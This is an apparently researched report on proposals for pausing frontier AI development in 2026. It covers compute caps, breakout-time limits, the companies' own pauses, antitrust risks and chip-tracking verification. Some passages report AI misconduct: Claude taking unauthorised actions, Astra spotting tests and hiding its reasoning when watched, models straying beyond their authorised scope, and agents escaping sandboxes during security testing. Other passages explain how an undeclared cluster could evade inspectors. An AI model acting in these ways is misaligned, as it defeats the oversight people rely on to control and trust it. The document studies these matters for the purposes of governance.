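slowdown = kᵖ, where p = (α + β) ÷ (1 + β).

Here k is the size of the cut, α is how strongly research output depends on compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If ideas become much harder to find, p approaches 1 and the slowdown from a tenfold cut approaches a factor of ten. If they stay easy to find, only α matters and the slowdown is smaller. Simulations with this version give a median slowdown of about six for a tenfold cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A slowdown of six means p is about 0.78.

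Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to 15% is a cut by a factor of about 4.3. With the same p, the slowdown would be

4.3^0.78 ≈ 3.1.

A stretch of progress that would otherwise take six months would then take about 19, a delay of roughly a year. The ends of the 80% interval give delays of about 7 and 16 months. This is a simplified illustration, not Larsen and Dean's own calculation, but it shows that a cut of this size could plausibly cause the one-year delay they estimate. The delay depends heavily on how long the same stretch would otherwise take. If it would take a year, the delay would be about two years.

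The people who made these estimates favour a pause. Lifland thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, so a finding that milder measures gain little supports his case. But Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

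The order of the measures is more believable than the exact delays, although several assumptions could change it:

- **How much AI helps with research.** *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a rival model in which better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, and more AI labour doesn't speed them up. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of AI's abilities halves too. In such a model, a waiting period would gain almost nothing, while a cap would still work. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration counts against this model, but its estimate was very uncertain.
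- **How much depends on pretraining.** Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge mainly from better pretraining. If a dangerous ability could come only from the next pretrained model, delaying that model by six weeks might delay the ability by nearly as long.
- **The length of the wait.** If the estimated delays grew in proportion, a nine-month waiting period would postpone full automation of AI research by roughly seven months and most office work by over a year. That would bring it close to the cap.
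- **The growth of computing power.** A 15% cap limits a share, so the permitted amount grows with the company. If total compute doubled every year, the company would have as much for capabilities research after about two years as it had before the cap.

The last problem is the easiest to fix. A law could set the cap as an absolute amount of compute, or lower the percentage as companies build more data centres.

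### Setting the limit by how long a cheater would need

A proposal from September 2026 assumes that not everyone will follow the rules, whereas delay estimates assume that everyone will. It sets the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the most capable AI the rules allow to gravely dangerous AI. It is modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb.

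The proposal counts AI as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack on people. The limit should leave a cheater at least two to three years away from building such an AI. The extra time allows for error, because a limit intended to give three years might give only one, and governments would need about a year to notice and respond. A fixed level that seemed safe could be a poor limit, since a cheater who started from a strong model could use it to speed up the remaining work.

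The permitted level would have to change with events. If somebody leaked an algorithm that made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order companies to delete their best model and go back to a weaker one. It could also reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold, because a cheater with fewer chips would need more time to train a prohibited model.

Existing models could generally stay in use under a pause, but this definition is the main exception. Its proposer believes that full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace, and that today's best models therefore already leave too little time. The proposer suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But published weights would survive, and the best open-weight models are only six to eight months behind, so deletion would set a cheater back by at most six to eight months.

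Limiting chips would probably do more. Suppose a leading company, at its current pace, would take 18 months to get from today's models to dangerous ones. If a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of five or six, a secret project with a tenth of that company's chips would take about seven and a half to nine years. A secret project with the same number of chips as the company would take only 18 months. On this estimate, how long a secret project would take depends mainly on whether inspectors could find a large hidden stock of chips. The estimate assumes that the project's algorithms are no better than everyone else's.

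### When should a pause start and end?

A pause that starts early is more likely to come before a dangerous model exists, but it gives safety researchers weaker models to study. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can identify the critical period precisely enough to time an absolute pause. It favors a cap that rises at a rate regulators can adjust as they learn more. IFP's version of pacing also starts only at a risk threshold.

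Adjustable limits are attractive if regulators get good evidence quickly, but METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models took months. Pausing immediately, as Lifland prefers, avoids this problem but might stop work that would have turned out to be harmless. A cap that is already in force and tightens automatically unless a regulator decides otherwise would depend less on regulators acting at the right time.

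The end of a pause creates a risk of its own. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" for the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it. Suppose companies would normally increase their largest training run fourfold each year, and a rule holds it constant for two years. If they kept buying chips, they could increase it

4 × 4 = 16 times

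as soon as the rule ended. According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been.

Larsen and Dean's cap could produce this kind of jump because companies would keep the chips they moved to serving customers. If the cap ended overnight, a company could raise the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 15% back to 64%, a more than fourfold increase. Raising the cap in steps would avoid the sudden jump, and evaluators could check the models produced at each step before the next increase.

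Choosing whether a pause should end on a fixed date or when a condition is met is harder. A company can wait out a pause with a fixed end date, as in the 2023 letter, without solving anything. But if the pause depends on a condition, such as the Statement's scientific consensus, it might last indefinitely because experts disagree. Lifland would also accept resuming development as slowly as possible if an international deal proved impossible and China's government was determined to race regardless. This exception makes the pause easier to defend in Washington, but it gives a company that wants the pause to end a reason to hope the talks collapse.

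A legislature could set the pause to expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, and require an independent report on the safety conditions before the vote. This would prevent the pause from becoming permanent by accident. Companies would still have a reason to do the safety work, because an unfavourable report would make renewal more likely, but they would also have a reason to lobby lawmakers against renewal.

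## What happened when AI companies paused on their own?

No legislature had ordered a pause on frontier training by early December 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused parts of their own work. These pauses were short, and most public information about them comes from the companies. They are still the best available evidence of how a pause works in practice.

### What had the companies promised?

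In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to The Next Web, its new policy commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI had already made a similar exception in its 2025 safety framework, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026).

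Such clauses make sense because holding back a dangerous model may protect nobody if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. But when several companies have an escape clause, the least careful of them can free all the others from their promises. The promises are also weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by stopping development of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The company decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

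### What stopped in 2026, and what continued?

The table lists the main pauses as the companies described them.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | RL in higher-risk practice environments, outside cyber evaluations | Other model development | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks | Staff moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning |
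| OpenAI, announced August 18 | RL on its latest models meant for release | Some other research | The Hugging Face attack, Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger test environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | As above | Until August 28 | More evidence about safeguards and alignment |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Security tests by its own agents | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs to flaws the tests found |
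| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still held back on November 18 | OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Weak misuse classifiers | Not stated | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks | Due to end in January, unless Anthropic extends it |
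| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Research with older models | A trial limit on self-improvement | 14 days per model | The period runs out |

OpenAI paused its largest training run in August after early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on September 3. Rodriguez says Astra's testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognised around half of its tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI used the pause to improve its security, but released Astra without answering the main question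 about the model's behaviour.

OpenAI has also ended its September halt, resuming RL and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw, in a compression tool called Brotli that much of the web uses, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 11-day pause produced useful results, but OpenAI could have run the same tests before it had a reason to stop.

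Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had less effect on OpenAI's market position than it might seem. On November 18, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back. By late November, according to thezvi, the company had released two later models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers security work and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune (2026) reports. But Axios noted that neither company was stopping development altogether.

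Anthropic later delayed pretraining of a frontier model by six weeks. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited the internal use of one model while it tested the model further. News reports have confused the delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the delay as a pause on releasing the company's latest model, but the delayed model does not exist yet. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and it isn't clear whether the release pause pushed those launches back or began after them.

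Amodei says no incident prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic has spent part of the time building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time but "far from all" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

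More than 100 technical employees are also moving from the teams that build Anthropic's models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who moved earlier. These moves could slow the company more than the delay, because they take people away from the research that continues during it.

### What did the pauses cost, and did rivals wait?

OpenAI says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but hasn't given a figure. The claim is believable because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI stopped. Anthropic had also kept working in August, while OpenAI was slowing work on Astra. Its staff were making heavy use of Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

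The pattern was similar when Anthropic delayed its own pretraining. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have delayed a training run in response. In November OpenAI had its two new models on the market, and Google had released Gemini Neon to very good reviews.

Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses on its own will fall further behind as AI does more of the research. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's models could do all of the rival's research, it might make several months' progress in that time, and the gap would keep growing. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work, though a day of agent work may be worth much less than a day of a good researcher's work.

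Investors took Anthropic's delay calmly. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at about that time, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the rise was worth roughly

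0.07 × $1.3 trillion = $91 billion.

The price rise counts against the idea that shareholders will immediately punish any voluntary delay, but it doesn't show that pausing is profitable. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Six weeks is also a short delay, although Amodei calls it substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

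### Could outsiders tell what had stopped?

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not which training runs it has stopped. OpenAI announced the October 1 restart on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have thought the halt was still in force.

An evaluator from METR and another from Redwood Research had recently worked inside OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but only while accompanied. OpenAI received their full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. Their visit ended on August 11, so they could not have checked the September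 halt. They also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period should be easier to check, because METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic. They could check whether researchers used a new model before the wait ended. But the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and Anthropic appears to decide which ones do.

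### Should a company stop alone?

Many critics think Anthropic's steps are far too small. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

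Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, has tried to work out how much time the 14-day wait would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. If no progress happened during each wait, the total delay would be

6 × 14 = 84 days.

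He thinks this is generous, because the point of no return might come sooner and research would not really stand still. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not voluntarily adopted a wait that long. Häggström considers that indefensible. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

People in the field call his position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply.

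When one company stops alone, the direct effect depends on how far behind its rivals are. If Anthropic stopped for good and another company was three months behind, that company would reach the same point about three months later, which is hardly more than Häggström's 84 days. Most of the benefit would have to come from the second half of SURA, the alarm that such a stop would cause among governments and other companies. The pauses of 2026 are little evidence of how they would react, because a leading company ending its frontier research would be a much bigger event than a six-week delay.

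### The companies' case for slowing down together

The companies and many of their staff would rather slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief.

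Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

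The second step could take several forms. For example, companies could agree that any model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before they develop it further. They could also limit training compute or their use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behavior directly, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Coordination would let companies do that work without losing their commercial advantage. This describes the incentives fairly, but it is also what a leading company would want, since an agreement that slowed everyone equally would leave Anthropic's position intact.

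### Why might an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has examined pacing agreements, explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in one of two ways.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are illegal *per se*, which means that courts don't look at their actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

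If three AI companies agreed not to train any model above a certain size for six months, their customers would probably get weaker models than they would have had under competition. A court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. If it did, a defense based on safety would probably fail.

A safety justification might not help much under the rule of reason either, because that test is about competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An AI company could argue that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a badly designed bridge, but it would still be asking a court to accept that competition is the problem.

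The legal risk also depends on how an agreement is worded. Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow down together and companies agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down.

The existing antitrust exemptions are limited. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government face lower damages. This would help companies studying alignment together, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial for pacing. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. The employees' letter is mostly a request for such a law, so it is legally safer than a private deal would be.

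### The lawsuit, and what a waiver would do

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their evidence includes the public support that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave the essay on the day it came out. They also cite the employees' letter as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

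Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone, but he doesn't want private companies to control the response.

The case looks weak on the public facts. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and posts supporting an essay are weak evidence of that. Their later conduct doesn't look like a joint slowdown either, since Anthropic launched a new model during OpenAI's halt and the two companies paused different work at different times. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about pacing.

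Amodei had expected legal trouble. He asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. How much a waiver would help depends on who grants it. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but that wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Congress could protect the companies from both kinds of lawsuit, but it would have to define the permitted talks tightly enough that the companies couldn't use them to discuss prices or keep out new competitors.

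Even a good waiver would only allow companies to make an agreement. It wouldn't require xAI or Meta to join, or stop a company from leaving when a rival got ahead. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid both problems, and would need no waiver because the companies wouldn't be making an agreement with each other. Amodei had moved towards this idea by November, when he suggested that Congress let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted.

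## How could anyone check that a pause is being kept?

Even if a law set the same limit for every AI company, someone would still have to check that the companies were keeping to it. When OpenAI ended its September halt, the public found out three weeks later, and only because OpenAI announced it. An international pause would be harder to check, because a government might help its own companies cheat.

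Most proposals would check a pause by tracking chips. AI improves through better algorithms, better data and more computing power. People can copy and hide algorithms and data, but frontier training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that outsiders can measure computing power, and that few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

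Very few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore see most new AI chips, although China has begun to build its own supply chain.

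Big data centres are also hard to hide. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw

100,000 × 700 W = 70 megawatts,

before cooling. A site like that needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

### What would MIRI's draft agreement require?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI include a full draft treaty in their paper. They want to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A shorter pause could use most of the same checks.

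The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its training data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

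The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the main ceiling, and many of their developers had published the weights. The draft tries to stop people from changing these models substantially, but not from using them.

To enforce the limits, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have 120 days to move these clusters into monitored facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to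 a shared facility and use them remotely.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Below it, a technical body would manage inspections and interpret the rules. Its head could change a training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. This would let the technical body respond quickly to a discovery that reduces the computing power needed for training.

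The arrangement works less well for inspections of suspicious sites. Once the Council called for one, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, gives countries no right to refuse. However, no country has ever requested such an inspection under the convention, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The draft does let both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body collects. The threat of looking very suspicious might also deter a country from using its veto.

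### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so each chip does

0.5 × 1,980 trillion = 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

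In 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, one chip does about 2.57 × 10²¹ operations. To reach the ceiling in that time, a developer would need

10²⁴ ÷ (2.57 × 10²¹) ≈ 390 chips.

The largest cluster that a country could leave undeclared has 16 chips. It would reach the ceiling in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. With 16-bit numbers, a run would take twice as many chips or twice as long. The table applies the faster speed to each of the draft's limits and to SB 53's threshold.

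| Size of run | Rule that uses it | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: permission needed above this | 4 | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ceiling on further training of older models | 39 | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ceiling on all training | 390 | 2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53: definition of a frontier model | 39,000 | 200 years |

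Training a forbidden model on an undeclared cluster would take two years, which is long enough to discourage most people. The ceiling on further training offers much less protection, because 16 chips could reach it in about ten weeks. This weakness matters if, as Mowshowitz argues, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came from training after pretraining. The technical body could lower the maximum size of an undeclared cluster to eight chips, an option Scher and colleagues mention, but this would only double the time needed.

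### Can inspectors find all the chips?

Counting new chips is the easier half of the job. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that this tracking should work today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few factories involved. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the eight proposals, the Compute Pause Button.

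Existing chips are harder to count. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence should do much better. They would need to, because even an inventory that was 99.9% complete would miss about 20,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, those chips would be enough for some 50 forbidden runs a month.

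Smuggling has left gaps in the sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government can use undercover operations and informers to find such chips at home, but it can't easily do so in another country.

Inspectors also have to confirm where the chips are. They can visit a declared data centre and compare the machines with the register. Software on the chips could also report their location, but existing chips would need an update that their owners might not install, and a determined state could probably defeat the security of today's chips. Scher and colleagues would use such software mainly against smugglers and private groups.

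The difficult part is showing that no other data centres exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Under their draft, a forbidden run needs only 390 chips for a month. Satellites would therefore do little to help enforce the draft's ceiling, and inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and spies.

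The draft's timetable reflects this problem. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would continue into the second year, even though the treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring in all of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping new chips from going astray, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored chips don't break the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. They don't tie this to one training size, because the answer depends on how long a run takes and how well somebody has hidden it. But their satellite figure gives a rough idea. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform

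10,000 × 2.57 × 10²¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in a month. Satellites alone can't reliably rule out month-long runs smaller than that. A longer run could be larger and still escape notice, so 2.6 × 10²⁵ is not a safe upper limit either. The same 10,000 chips would pass SB 53's threshold in less than four months.

Two of the eight proposals, including the Compute Pause Button, have no specific measure for finding hidden chips, possibly on the assumption that intelligence agencies would look for them anyway. The omission still matters because the other checks work only on chips that inspectors already know about.

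### Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Most versions of a pause would leave existing models in use, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from this ordinary use, which engineers call inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. With the methods of 2025, training therefore needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could require slower connections in data centres that are only supposed to serve customers, which would make large training runs there impractical.

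Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can already help check that a pause is being kept. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that they can tell whether a customer is doing large-scale training or inference, and how much computing power the customer is using, from information they largely already have. They don't need to read the customer's data. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust a business's checks on its own customers.

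Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks. Some ordinary use is also a problem, because a company could have an existing model do AI research without training anything new. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of AI, suggests it matters now.

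A stricter check would confirm that a data centre did exactly the work its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" that could contribute to such a check. This RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not gone through peer review when RAND released it.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 |
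|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions common, but serious security problems unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needed development, but could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, and a trusted computer repeats samples of it | Needed development, but could fit existing chips |
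| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready in simple forms, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informers, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use, but hard for other countries to verify |

A company might declare that it spent a month running certain programs on certain data. Inspectors could pick samples of that work and repeat them on a computer they trust. Matching results would show that the declared work was real. The inspectors could then use readings from power sensors to estimate how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounted for much less than that, the company would have to explain the difference.

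The estimate has to be accurate, because a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only about 4% of what 10,000 H100s can do in a month, and about 0.4% of what 100,000 can do. This makes a low ceiling hard to check in a very large data centre, even if inspectors know about every chip in it. The report by Baker and colleagues covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism doesn't extend to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs 390 chips for one month.

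*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford, treats which activities to check and how much doubt to accept as political choices. Its technical options include having both sides verify the hardware and code, and "confidential computing", in which a chip processes data in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. These methods matter because companies and armies won't agree to checks that expose their models or secrets.

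Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that together they would cover each other's weaknesses. That is probably too generous to the three layers that depend on people. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and the chances were independent, all three together would have a chance of

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%.

But they aren't independent. A state that could keep its staff from talking to inspectors could probably keep them from becoming whistleblowers too.

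The technical layers need more time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and others that it would take two to five years to develop chip monitoring features that are secure against a capable state trying to avoid detection. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the year after that estimate, so they counted the two to five years from 2025. Adding the features to existing chips might take another year or two. Less secure versions could be ready within months.

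According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a start-up called Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the failures as well as the successes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design built around network taps that would not require the two sides to trust the same chip. No two countries are known to be using either system to check each other's AI work.

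Until the technology is ready, the draft relies on inspectors who stay at the data centres, helped by cameras and power readings. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a shutdown as the last resort. It is technically reliable, but it would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so governments would be reluctant to order it when the evidence was merely unclear. The draft also lets countries negotiate less intrusive checks for military and intelligence data centres. Countries might refuse to sign without this exception, but it would weaken the checks at the sites where their rivals are likely to be most suspicious.

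### How could one country check its own companies?

Checks are easier within a country. The government can demand invoices and electricity bills, send in auditors without negotiating a treaty, and prosecute people who lie to them. It also runs less risk of exposing its companies' secrets to a rival state.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that each frontier company regularly report how much of its computing power goes to making AI more capable, to safety research and to serving outside customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would then check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using any others.

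Suppose a law limits AI research and development to 10% of a company's computing power, and a company declares 500,000 H100s, with 50,000 of them used for this work. The auditors examine the declared chips and find that the figures are right. But if the company also rents 25,000 chips that it left out of its accounts, and uses them all for research, the true share is

(50,000 + 25,000) ÷ 525,000 ≈ 14%.

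Checking only the declared chips would miss the violation. The auditors would also need the company's purchase records and its contracts with cloud providers.

Lifland argues that nearly all proposals for slowing AI need accounts like these, even those that don't mention computing power. To check a waiting period, for instance, auditors have to know that none of the company's chips are running the new model for research, and that the company isn't getting the same help from another company's model. Rules about safeguards are hard to check for a similar reason, because a company could follow them on the chips that auditors see and ignore them elsewhere.

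Lifland accepts that a delay to a training run might be verifiable without full accounts. But he thinks such a delay achieves little while other research continues, in line with his group's low estimate for a six-week delay to pretraining. He adds that someone could steal the improvements made during the delay.

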